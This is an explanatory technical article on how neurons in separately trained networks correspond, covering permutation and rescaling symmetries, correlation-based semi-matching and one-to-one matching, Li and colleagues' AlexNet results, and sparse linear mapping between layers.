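# Partial one-to-one neuron correspondence between independently trained networks

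## Neurons, layers and the freedom to reorder them

Partial one-to-one neuron correspondence is a pattern seen between two neural networks that have the same design and training data but start from different random weights. The two networks usually perform about equally well. Some neurons in one network have a near-exact counterpart in the other, some correspond only in small groups, and some have no known counterpart. The pattern matters for explaining networks neuron by neuron, because an explanation of a neuron found in only one training run applies to little beyond that run. It also matters for merging separately trained networks by averaging their weights, which makes little sense if the average mixes unrelated neurons.

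A neural network is a function built in layers. In a fully connected layer, each neuron takes the list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The neurons' outputs form the list that the next layer receives. In a convolutional layer, the usual building block of image networks, each channel applies one small set of weights at every position of the image to produce a map of outputs. Researchers who compare networks count each channel as one neuron.

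A number called the random seed determines the random weights from which training begins. An optimiser then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on the training data. Different seeds lead to different final weights, even when accuracy is nearly the same. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), the paper that began this line of research, used four image classifiers whose accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of one another.

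### Reordering a layer

The smallest network that shows the problem has a single hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output:

$$f(x) = V\,\sigma(Wx).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $W$ is a table of weights with one row for each hidden neuron, $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity, which acts on each entry of the list separately, and $V$ holds the outgoing weights, one column for each hidden neuron. Biases would only travel along with their neurons, so they can stay out. With three neurons, two inputs and one output, take

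$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}3\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The neurons compute the sums 1, 2 and −1. ReLU turns these into 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 3·1 − 1·2 + 5·0 = 1.

Now list the same neurons in the order third, first, second. The rows of $W$ move, and the columns of $V$ have to move with them:

$$PW=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad VP^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}5&3&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

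The sums are −1, 1 and 2, ReLU gives 0, 1 and 2, and the output is 5·0 + 3·1 − 1·2 = 1 again.

The matrix $P$ that does the shuffling is a permutation matrix: a square table with a single 1 in every row and every column and zeros elsewhere. Since $\sigma$ treats every entry alike and separately, shuffling a list and then applying $\sigma$ gives the same result as applying $\sigma$ and then shuffling, so $\sigma(Pz)=P\sigma(z)$. It follows that

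$$VP^{-1}\sigma(PWx)=VP^{-1}P\,\sigma(Wx)=V\sigma(Wx)=f(x)$$

for every input $x$ and every permutation $P$. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, trace this fact to work by Hecht-Nielsen in 1990, and note that it extends to deep networks through each pair of adjacent layers. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) gives the same rule for the channels of a convolutional layer.

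A layer of $M$ neurons has $M!$ orderings. For 96 neurons, the width of the first layer in the classifiers of 2015, this gives about $10^{150}$ sets of weights that compute the same function. Standard practice is to draw every neuron's starting weights in a layer from the same distribution, so every training run has an equally likely counterpart that differs only in the order of the neurons. There is therefore no reason to expect neuron 5 in one network to match neuron 5 in another. Even if the first network's neuron 5 has an exact twin in the other network's 96-neuron layer, the chance that the twin is also number 5 is 1 in 96.

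### Why a rotation is not free

A reordering keeps each neuron intact, whereas a rotation treats the outputs of a layer as the coordinates of a point and turns the axes, so that every new neuron is a weighted mixture of old ones. If rotations, like reorderings, always left the network's function unchanged, training could produce any mixture, and there would be little sense in looking for counterparts of single neurons. Rotations do leave the function unchanged in a network with no nonlinearity. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) gives the two-layer case: if $W$ is replaced by $RW$ and $V$ by $VR^{-1}$, the rotation $R$ cancels.

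ReLU prevents the cancellation. In the three-neuron network, rotating the first two neurons by about 53 degrees makes the new first sum 0.6 times the old first minus 0.8 times the old second, and the new second sum 0.8 times the old first plus 0.6 times the old second. For the input (3, 2), the old sums 1 and 2 become −1 and 2. For the input (3.2, 2.8), the old sums 0.4 and 2.8 become −2 and 2. ReLU sends both pairs to 0 and 2, and the third neuron is at zero for both inputs. The hidden layer is now identical for the two inputs, so no choice of $V$ and no number of further layers can produce different outputs for them, whereas the original network's outputs were 1 and −1.6.

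Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a factor α > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by α still leaves the network's output unchanged, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). For example, doubling the first neuron's incoming weights to (2, −2) and halving its outgoing weight to 1.5 raises the sum from 1 to 2 on the input (3, 2), but the contribution to the output stays at 3. A negative factor would switch the neuron off on every input where it had been on.

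Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, proved that there is nothing else of this kind. They asked which invertible matrices $A$, applied before the nonlinearity, have an exact equivalent $B$ after it, so that $\sigma(Az)=B\sigma(z)$ for every $z$. Differentiating both sides gives, for each pair of neurons $i$ and $j$,

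$$\sigma'\Big(\sum_k a_{ik}z_k\Big)\,a_{ij}=b_{ij}\,\sigma'(z_j).$$

The right-hand side depends on $z_j$ alone. If row $i$ of $A$ had a non-zero entry besides $a_{ij}$, changing the corresponding $z_k$ could alter the slope on the left and break the equation. Each row of $A$ therefore has exactly one non-zero entry, and since $A$ is invertible, these entries fall in different columns. That makes $A$ a permutation times a diagonal matrix, and for ReLU the diagonal numbers must be positive. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, permits only reordering, while tanh, a similar curve centred on zero, also permits flipping a neuron's sign. A radial activation permits rotation, as Zhao and colleagues point out, but it isn't elementwise, because it rescales the whole list by a factor that depends on the list's length.

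Algebraically, an exact repair on all possible inputs is impossible, but a trained network only has to handle realistic inputs, so later layers might still learn to compensate well enough. Two experiments tested this on small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. Godfrey and colleagues transformed one layer, froze the network up to that point and trained the rest for another 50 epochs (passes through the data). A random rotation reduced accuracy much more than a random reordering with positive rescaling. Brown and colleagues rotated and froze the layers one after another, retraining the remainder each time. The damage grew with depth and was about as bad as leaving the frozen layers untrained. I think these results show only that the directions of individual neurons matter. They don't show whether separate training runs arrive at the same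 directions, since several different sets might work equally well.

Networks can also compute exactly the same function without being reorderings of one another. The output stays the same if the first neuron of the example is split into two copies with outgoing weights 1 and 2, or if a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero is added, whatever its incoming weights. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogued such changes for networks with one hidden layer and proved that, at the level of the neurons' outputs, all of them reduce to adding, duplicating and rescaling neurons, or undoing those steps. Equivalent ReLU networks share a core: for every bend that the function cannot do without, each network has at least one neuron that switches on or off along that line. Anything beyond the core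 may differ freely, so a neuron without a counterpart does not necessarily mean that two networks compute different functions.

Often, though, the functions differ too. Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR, which means reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Starting from random weights, they obtained six distinct solutions, which fell into two families that compute different functions.

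### Comparing neurons by their outputs

Because the numbering is arbitrary, neurons have to be paired before they can be compared across networks. One way to pair them is by their weights. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) joins each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights into one list, then reorders the neurons of every network until the lists are as close as possible to a common average. This is sound with one hidden layer, because the input features and output classes are the same in every network. In a deeper network, the incoming weights of a third-layer neuron are indexed by second-layer neurons, whose numbering is also arbitrary, so the layers have to be reordered jointly.

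The other approach compares neurons by their outputs instead of their weights. Both networks receive the same fixed set of inputs, and a neuron's outputs on those inputs form its activation vector. Entry $k$ corresponds to input $k$ in both networks, however the neurons are numbered, so any neuron in one network can be compared directly with any neuron in the other. For a channel of a convolutional layer, the vector has one entry for each position in each image.

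The usual measure of agreement between two activation vectors $u$ and $v$ is the Pearson correlation,

$$r(u,v)=\frac{\sum_k (u_k-\bar u)(v_k-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (u_k-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (v_k-\bar v)^2}},$$

where $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the averages of the two lists. It is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Multiplying either list by a positive number leaves it unchanged, and the rescaling symmetry makes that property essential. Suppose a neuron has the activation vector (0, 1, 2, 5) on four inputs, and another network contains the same neuron at twice the scale, with (0, 2, 4, 10), along with an unrelated neuron at (3, 2, 2, 1). By ordinary distance the unrelated neuron is the closer of the two, at 5.1 against 5.5. By correlation the doubled neuron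 scores exactly 1 and the unrelated one −0.94. In a ReLU network a strongly negative correlation is no match, because a sign flip changes the function; in a tanh network it could be a perfect one.

The correlation between two neurons depends on the inputs used to measure it, so a pair that responds similarly to photographs might respond differently to line drawings. Correlation also doesn't measure whether later layers use a neuron, so a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can still correlate strongly with one in the other network.

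### Local and distributed codes

Whether a single neuron can have a counterpart in another network depends on how its layer represents features. A feature is a property of the input that the layer's outputs track, such as an edge at a certain angle or the presence of a face. In a local code, one neuron represents one feature, while in a distributed code, a pattern over several neurons represents a feature, and each of those neurons takes part in several features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies layers that represent more features than they have neurons.

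Suppose two features A and B vary independently and equally strongly over the inputs. One network has a neuron for each. The other has a neuron for their sum and a neuron for their difference, with a constant added to keep the difference positive. Each neuron's absolute correlation with its best match in the other network is then only about 0.71, but the two pairs carry identical information, since A and B are weighted sums of the other pair's outputs. Matching neurons one to one would miss most of this shared information.

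A search for a neuron's counterpart can therefore find one neuron in the other network whose activation vector is nearly the same up to scale, find a match only when the neuron is grouped with a few others, or find nothing. If it finds nothing, the feature may be absent from the other network, or it may be in a different layer or spread across too many neurons for the method to detect.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives conditions under which neurons should match one to one. It distinguishes weak alignment, where a linear map (plus a constant) carries one network's layer onto the other's, from strong alignment, where the individual neurons match up to reordering and rescaling. Yamins and Nayebi proved that if two ReLU networks are exactly weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, then a neuron in the earlier layer has its own match if its sum crosses zero on some of the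 task's inputs and the next layer gives it a non-zero weight. The reason is similar to the one in the rotation example. A linear map cannot erase the kink that ReLU puts into a neuron's output, so the kinks have to line up. The theorem does not cover the sum-and-difference pair, because ReLU does not change a neuron's sum when a constant keeps it positive on every input.

The theorem also implies that if a task cannot be solved to a given loss with fewer than $m$ used neurons in a layer of width $d$, and the network solves it to that loss, at least a share $m/d$ of the neurons must match. For example, if the task needs 40 neurons and the layer has 100, at least 40% must match. But separately trained networks are almost never exactly weakly aligned, as Yamins and Nayebi note before deriving an approximate version, and nobody can determine $m$ for a practical task. Experiments are therefore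 needed to measure how much of one trained network corresponds to another, and in which layers and at which widths the correspondence is greatest.

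## Pairing neurons one to one by their activations

Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski, Jeff Clune, Hod Lipson and John Hopcroft ran the first such experiment, which compared four classifiers. They presented early results at a workshop in 2015 and published the full paper at the ICLR conference in 2016. Later researchers reused their pairing procedure, sometimes unchanged.

### Four networks trained on ImageNet

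The four networks follow AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, and three fully connected layers, fc6 to fc8. Its designers split it across two graphics processors, so some channels received input from only half of the preceding layer. Li and colleagues removed the split because they wanted to study only the groupings that arise in training. Removing it also allows the neurons within a layer to be reordered in any way, whereas in the split network a neuron can't move from one half to the other without losing its connections.

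They trained the network from four random seeds and named the results Net1 to Net4. Top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first guess is correct, was 58.65%, 58.73%, 58.79% and 58.84%, compared with 59.3% for the original network.

Li and colleagues computed the activation vectors on the competition's validation set, 50,000 photographs outside the training data. A conv1 channel produces a map of 55 × 55 outputs per image, so its vector has about 151 million entries. For each layer, they put the correlations between two networks into a table with one row for each neuron of the first network and one column for each neuron of the second. The conv1 table is 96 × 96. They compared neurons only within the same layer, so a feature that Net1 computes in conv3 and Net2 in conv4 would count as missing.

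Correlation ignores the scale of neurons' outputs, which varied a great deal between the networks. A conv2 neuron in Net1 that responds to horizontal lines had an average output of 121.8, while similar neurons in Net2 and Net4 averaged 27.2 and 26.9. Sorting neurons by average output would not have matched them, because the two most active conv1 neurons in Net1 respond to plain patches of black or light blue, and none of the eight most active in Net2 or Net3 do.

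This comparison still depends on position, so two channels that detect the same edge a few pixels apart would correlate less than perfectly. This is probably a small problem, since Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, cite earlier work in which the best spatial shift between convolutional layers was close to zero.

### Two ways of choosing partners

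Semi-matching pairs each neuron of Net1 with the Net2 neuron that correlates with it most strongly, which is the largest entry in its row. Several Net1 neurons may share a partner, and some Net2 neurons may have none. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, turn the procedure into a single score by averaging these largest entries. If $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ of the first network and neuron $j$ of the second, and the first network has $N$ neurons in the layer, the score is

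$$s_{\text{semi}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j r_{ij}.$$

One-to-one matching pairs each neuron in one network with a different neuron in the other, using the permutation $\pi$ that maximises the total correlation $\sum_i r_{i,\pi(i)}$.

Take three neurons in each network, numbered 1 to 3 in Net1 (rows) and labelled a, b and c in Net2 (columns), with these invented correlations:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.40&0.10\\0.80&0.50&0.15\\0.20&0.70&0.30\end{pmatrix}$$

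Semi-matching pairs neurons 1 and 2 with a and neuron 3 with b, for an average correlation of 0.82. Of the six possible one-to-one matchings, the one with the highest total correlation pairs 1 with a, 2 with c and 3 with b, for an average of 0.60. Neuron 2's correlation with its partner is then only 0.15, although its correlation with neuron a is 0.80. The second-best matching would raise neuron 2's correlation to 0.50 but lower neuron 3's from 0.70 to 0.30, so its total is slightly lower.

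Semi-matching takes the best entry in each row without restriction, so its total can never be lower than that of one-to-one matching. The total depends on which network one starts from. Starting from Net2, neuron a goes to 1, and both b and c go to 3, for an average of 0.65 instead of the 0.82 from Net1. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (2020) describes this asymmetry and notes that rearranging Net2 to follow the semi-matching may change the function it computes, since some neurons appear twice and others disappear. In the example, the layer rearranged to match Net1 would hold a twice, b once and c not at all, whereas one-to-one matching keeps all three.

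Semi-matching also inflates the scores of wide layers. Khosla and Williams illustrate this with two three-neuron networks that have nothing in common and a six-neuron network that resembles both. Each small network scores 1 against the large network and 0 against the other small one. Li and colleagues compared layers of equal width, so neither network had this advantage, but neurons in their wider layers still had more candidate matches.

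One-to-one matching that maximizes total correlation can separate two neurons that are each other's best match. Suppose neuron 1 correlates at 0.90 with neuron a and 0.85 with neuron b, while neuron 2 correlates at 0.80 with a and 0.10 with b. Neurons 1 and a are each other's best match, but pairing them leaves 2 with b, for a total of 1.00. The procedure instead pairs 1 with b and 2 with a, for a total of 1.65.

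There are too many ways to pair 96 neurons to try them all, but fast algorithms can find the best pairing. Li and colleagues name the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, published in 1973, which in its standard form finds the largest possible number of pairs when pairs have no weights. Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, treat the task as an assignment problem. They minimize the sum of $1-r$ over all pairs, where $r$ is a pair's correlation, which is equivalent to maximizing the total correlation. They solve it with the Hungarian algorithm, whose running time grows with the cube of the layer's width, so 96 neurons take on the order of a million steps.

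The Hungarian algorithm uses an upper bound on the total. Each row gets a number $p_i$ and each column a number $q_j$, chosen so that $p_i+q_j$ is at least $r_{ij}$ for every entry in the table. A one-to-one pairing uses every row and every column exactly once, so its total cannot exceed the sum of all these numbers. In the three-neuron example, the row numbers 0.30, 0.15 and 0.35 and the column numbers 0.65, 0.35 and 0 satisfy this condition and add up to 1.80. The best pairing found above also has a total of 1.80, so no other pairing can have a higher one. The algorithm adjusts the numbers until the bound equals the total of some pairing.

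### The best and worst matches

In conv1, the two methods chose the same partner for most neurons, especially those with high correlations. Under semi-matching, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Li and colleagues also compared the image patches that most activated each neuron. In each of the first three layers, the neurons in the eight best pairs looked like near-perfect counterparts, while those in the eight worst pairs did not resemble each other.

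Where the methods disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may devote different numbers of neurons to the same job. For example, if six filters in Net1 together cover human faces and only five do in Net2, one-to-one matching can pair five of Net1's filters with face filters, but the sixth is left with a filter that may have almost no relation to faces. Its score is then low even though Net2 also has face filters.

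The paper offers the face filters as a hypothesis, which matching alone can't confirm. A clustering analysis in the same paper provides some support, since it found groups of unequal size, such as four neurons in one network and three in the other that respond to green objects.

### Neurons with no partner above 0.5

For each layer, Li and colleagues reported the percentage of Net1's neurons that have no match in Net2 with a correlation above 0.5. The table also shows the percentage and approximate number of neurons that do have such a match, calculated from the published percentages and layer widths.

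| Layer | Neurons | No match above 0.5 | Match above 0.5 | Neurons with such a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 83% | about 80 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 63% | about 161 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 37% | about 142 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 8% | about 31 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 25% | about 64 |

Across the five layers, about 35% of the neurons have a match. There are no figures for the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7, which contain most of the network's neurons (4,096 each).

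Li and colleagues plot both semi-matching and one-to-one matching but don't state which one the table's percentages come from. Their wording, "no match", fits semi-matching better, and semi-matching can pair two Net1 neurons with the same Net2 neuron. In the three-neuron example, all three neurons exceed 0.5 under semi-matching but only two do under one-to-one matching. If the percentages do come from semi-matching, the 83% for conv1 and the other figures in the table are upper bounds on the share of neurons that can be paired one to one at the same time.

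A correlation above 0.5 is also a fairly loose standard of similarity. The square of the correlation is the share of one neuron's variance that a linear prediction from the other explains. At 0.5 this is a quarter, so two neurons just above that threshold may differ in most of what they do. The pairs above 0.5 therefore range from near-duplicates to neurons that are only loosely related.

Net2 may still contain the information carried by a neuron that has no match there. The same paper found that a weighted sum of a few neurons in one network could often predict a conv1 or conv2 neuron in the other.

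The percentages fall steadily from conv1 to conv4 and recover a little in conv5. The paper describes the layers less consistently. According to one sentence, average correlations are highest in conv1 and conv5, with worse matches in between, but according to the next, conv1 and conv2 are more convergent than conv3, conv4 and conv5. The caption of the figure that plots the averages lists conv1 as the best layer and conv4 as the worst.

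The sensible reading is that conv5 does better than conv4 and worse than the first three layers, which agrees with the percentages, the second sentence and the caption. The first sentence could still be right, because averages and shares above a threshold can disagree. For example, a layer in which every neuron had a correlation of 0.49 would have nearly the same average as a layer split evenly between 0.9 and 0.1, but the shares above 0.5 would be 0% and 50%. However, 63% of conv2's neurons are above 0.5 and only 25% of conv5's are, which makes it hard to rank conv5 above conv2.

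Li and colleagues connect the dip with earlier evidence from work led by Yosinski that middle layers are harder to optimise. Kapoor and colleagues compared ResNet and VGG networks, two later families of image classifiers, and found that correspondence was strongest in the earliest layers and weakened with depth.

### Mutual information as a check

Correlation measures only linear relations. Suppose one neuron outputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on five inputs, and another outputs 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The second neuron's output is the squared distance of the first's from 2, so the first determines the second, but their correlation is 0.

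Li and colleagues therefore repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one neuron's output reduces uncertainty about the other's:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the probability that the first neuron's output is $a$ while the second's is $b$, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the probabilities of each output on its own. The sum is 0 when the two outputs are independent and grows as one becomes more informative about the other. To estimate the probabilities, Li and colleagues drew 60,000 random activation samples and sorted each neuron's outputs into bins holding 5% of the values each. They added a bin for outputs at or near zero because ReLU produces many of them.

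Matching by mutual information instead of correlation gave qualitatively the same pairs, and seven of the eight best conv1 pairs did not change. This is good evidence that correlation finds the near-duplicates, but weaker evidence about the neurons without a match, for which a missed nonlinear relation would matter most. Li and colleagues show only the best and worst pairs in conv1 and conv2 for this comparison, and they give no mutual-information equivalent of the 92% in conv4.

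Where in the neuron one measures activation can also matter. Tatro and colleagues note that the original method uses outputs after the nonlinearity, but that one could instead use the sums before it. Suppose two ReLU neurons have sums of −3, −1, 1, 2 and −1, −3, 1, 2 on the same four inputs. After ReLU both produce 0, 0, 1, 2 and correlate perfectly, whereas the sums correlate at only 0.73. Since later layers receive only the outputs, the correlation between outputs is more relevant to the function the network computes. When Tatro and colleagues used the pairs to connect two networks by a path of low loss, pairing by correlation of outputs worked better than minimising the distance between sums.

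### Threshold, sample and baseline

The 0.5 cutoff for a match has no particular basis in the data, and Li and colleagues call it "some modest threshold". Conv1 correlations ran from near 1 down to about 0.3, so a threshold of 0.3 would have left almost no conv1 neurons unmatched, and one of 0.9 would have left many more. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) used the same matching to merge networks in *REPAIR*, and report that a typical aligned pair has a correlation of about 0.4. Such a pair would count as unmatched under the 0.5 threshold, although 0.4 is well above zero.

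Li and colleagues also reported these percentages for only one of the six possible pairs among the four networks, Net1 and Net2. There is no estimate of how much the figures would vary between pairs, and in conv1 one neuron changes the result by about one percentage point.

Comparing only two networks is a bigger problem for Li and colleagues' conclusion that the poorly matched filters are rare and not always learned. Such a comparison cannot distinguish a feature that half of all training runs find from one that only Net1 found. Including Net3 and Net4 could have begun to separate these cases. If every run finds a feature independently with probability one half, the chance that all three other networks miss it is only 1 in 8, so most such features in Net1 would have turned up at least once elsewhere.

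The lack of a baseline is an even more serious problem. The best of many candidates will correlate fairly well with a neuron even when none of them is a real counterpart, and this effect grows with the width of the layer. Suppose the correlations between unrelated neurons are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 96 candidates would then average about 0.25, and the best of 384 about 0.30. This effect can't explain why matches become scarcer from conv1 to conv4, since the later layers are wider, which should make matches more common. But the spread of correlations between unrelated neurons may also differ between layers. Two edge detectors in conv1 with somewhat different orientations both respond where a photograph has strong contrast, so they correlate without being the same neuron. Some of the 83% could come from this shared response.

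More images would not remove this effect, because it isn't sampling error. Tatro and colleagues obtained the same matching with 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 training images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The 2015 experiment needed a comparison that keeps a layer's overall structure but destroys the identity of its neurons, such as a random rotation of one network's activations. Kapoor and colleagues later ran that comparison and found that rotated activations usually match less well than the originals, but not badly.

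### The same pairing on newer networks

Ten years of architecture design separate AlexNet from the image classifiers of the early 2020s, and language models work quite differently, so the percentages from 2015 may not apply to these newer networks. Several groups have since applied the matching, or a similar method, to other networks.

Tatro and colleagues applied this matching procedure to three architectures and three image datasets. They plotted the mean correlation between neurons with the same index before and after matching, and the mean was higher after matching in every layer. The procedure maximises this mean, so an increase was certain on the inputs used for matching, and only its size is informative.

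Kapoor and colleagues matched neurons one to one between pairs of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 networks that differ only in their random seed. In the ImageNet-trained networks, the correlation after matching was between 0.20 and 0.29 in each architecture's worst layer and between 0.72 and 0.80 in its best. They used only the central position of each channel's map, whereas Li and colleagues used every position, and they scored whole layers instead of counting neurons above a threshold. The wide gap between the best and worst layers still resembles the one in AlexNet.

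The matched share looks much smaller in language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee et al. (2024) correlated neuron activations over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, and counted 1–5% of the neurons as universal. Their standard is stricter than a single match with a correlation above 0.5, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 35% from AlexNet.

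*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) is the largest repeat so far, covering language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. It pairs two neurons only when each is the other's best match across all layers of the two networks. In the three-neuron example, this rule would pair 1 with a and 3 with b, and leave 2 and c unpaired. The rule avoids both the reused partners of semi-matching and the forced pairs of one-to-one matching.

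The procedure sets no minimum correlation, so a weak pair can qualify. The highest correlation in any table belongs to a mutual pair (barring ties), so even two unrelated networks yield at least one. Dravid and colleagues checked for this by running the procedure on untrained networks. They found few pairs, and the number showed no systematic trend with size.

The number of mutual pairs between trained networks grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A tenfold increase in neurons gives about three to five times as many pairs, so the matched share falls to between a third and a half of what it was. These comparisons are between different model families, such as Pythia and OPT, so the counts do not measure the correspondence between two runs of the same network. Differences in architecture and training data may account for some of the missing matches.

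## Small groups of neurons that correspond as groups

The sum-and-difference pair described earlier shows how two neurons can correspond perfectly to two others as a pair even though none of the four has a good partner of its own. Suppose two neurons in network A produce signals $a_1$ and $a_2$ that are centred (their averages are zero), uncorrelated and equally strong, and two neurons in network B produce

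$$b_1=\frac{a_1+a_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad b_2=\frac{a_1-a_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

On four inputs, for instance, $a_1$ = (1, 1, −1, −1) and $a_2$ = (1, −1, 1, −1) give $b_1$ = (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) and $b_2$ = (0, 1.41, −1.41, 0). Every neuron in A correlates at 0.71 with every neuron in B, except that $a_2$ and $b_2$ correlate at −0.71. Either neuron in B alone therefore explains half the variance of a neuron in A. Together they explain all of it, since $a_1=(b_1+b_2)/\sqrt2$ and $a_2=(b_1-b_2)/\sqrt2$, which means that the two pairs are different axes for the same plane of signals.

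Correspondence between larger groups can be harder to detect from correlations between individual neurons. If a neuron is an even mix of $k$ uncorrelated neurons, it correlates with each of them at $1/\sqrt k$, which is 0.5 for four neurons and 0.25 for sixteen. Li and colleagues used a cutoff of correlation above 0.5. The pair above would meet it and an even mix of four would narrowly miss it, although both groups correspond perfectly.

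### Predicting a neuron from the other network

Li and colleagues looked for such groups by training a mapping layer, a weight matrix $W$ that predicts the output of each neuron in a layer of Net2 from the outputs of all the neurons in the same layer of Net1. The prediction for neuron $j$ is $\hat y_j=\sum_i w_{ji}x_i$, where the $x_i$ are the Net1 outputs. In a convolutional layer, the same weights apply at every image position, and each prediction uses only the Net1 outputs at that position. One-to-one matching is the special case in which $W$ is a permutation matrix.

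They first rescaled all channels to the same mean and standard deviation, because the channels with the largest outputs would otherwise have dominated the error. They then trained $W$ to minimise

$$\sum_j \mathrm{E}\big[(y_j-\hat y_j)^2\big]+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|w_{ji}|,$$

where E is the average over images and positions. The last term is an L1 penalty, a charge proportional to the size of every weight. With λ = 0 the map is dense, so each prediction can use all the neurons at once. As λ grows, more and more weights become exactly zero, and the map comes closer to pairing single neurons.

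A simplified case shows why. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated, all variances are 1, and the formula uses half the squared error. The best weight is then the correlation between input and target, moved towards zero by λ, or zero if the correlation is smaller than λ. At λ = 0.3, a neuron that correlates at 0.9 with one input and 0.3 with another keeps a weight of 0.6 on the first and none on the second, which leaves a single partner. For $b_1$ in the example above, both weights fall from 0.71 to 0.41 and reach zero together at λ = 0.71, so no value of λ gives it a one-to-one match.

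Li and colleagues reported these average prediction errors after 4,500 training steps:

| Penalty λ | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.170 | 0.372 | 0.434 | 0.478 | 0.484 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.169 | 0.368 | 0.427 | 0.470 | 0.478 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.162 | 0.337 | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.439 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.172 | 0.392 | 0.462 | 0.477 | 0.436 |
| 10⁻² | 0.484 | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.489 | 0.478 |
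| 10⁻¹ | 0.517 | 0.514 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.477 |

In conv1 and conv2, the prediction error hardly changes up to a penalty of λ = 10⁻³ and then jumps. The penalty chosen for conv1 was 10⁻²·⁶ (about 0.0025), which gave an error of 0.235 with an average of 4.7 of the 96 neurons per prediction. The penalty chosen for conv2 was 10⁻³, which gave an average of 2.5 of the 256 neurons. The researchers concluded that one or a few neurons in one network can predict each neuron in the other.

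An error of 0.392 is best judged against the error of a map that always predicts the average. The paper doesn't give this baseline, but it can be inferred. The paper's networks were trained with the software library Caffe, whose documentation page *Euclidean Loss Layer* defines squared-error loss with a factor of one half. If the mapping layers used that loss, the baseline would be 0.5. The two strongest penalties should remove nearly all the weights, and their errors, between 0.477 and 0.518, are consistent with that baseline.

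On this reading, the dense map explains about 66% of the variance in conv1 and 26% in conv2, and the sparse maps explain about 53% and 22%. A few neurons therefore explain most of the variance that the dense map explains, though in conv2 even the dense map does not explain much. The lower average number of weights per neuron in conv2 (2.5, compared with 4.7 in conv1) does not mean that conv2 is closer to one-to-one, because a neuron that nothing predicts receives no weights and pulls the average down.

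The penalty also makes sparse maps look somewhat worse than they are, because it shrinks the remaining nonzero weights. With the loss assumed here, the reduction on the correlation scale is λ times the number of channels, or about 0.24 for conv1 and 0.26 for conv2 at the chosen penalties. Even a conv1 neuron with a perfect match in the other network would get a weight of 0.76 on that match instead of 1, leaving 6% of its variance unexplained.

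### Why the deeper layers failed

The maps for conv3, conv4 and conv5 predicted poorly even without a penalty. Li and colleagues could not explain why and reported no further mapping results for those layers. They suggested that the networks might have learned different features there, or that training had produced a poor map.

Poor training explains at least part of the failure. In every layer, the error is lower at λ = 10⁻⁴ than at λ = 0. This is impossible for fully trained maps on the data used to fit them, because the best unpenalised map has the lowest error. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because each conv3 prediction has only 384 weights and every image supplies 169 positions. The conv5 results also point to poor training. A quarter of conv5 neurons had a single partner with a correlation above 0.5. If that share is similar in both directions, those partners alone would explain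 more than 6% of the layer's variance, but the unpenalised map explained about 3%.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, attribute the problem to poor local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves although better ones exist. A single linear layer with a squared error and an L1 penalty has no poor local minima, so slow convergence seems a likelier cause. According to Caffe's documentation, step-by-step gradient training is not the best way to solve linear least-squares problems.

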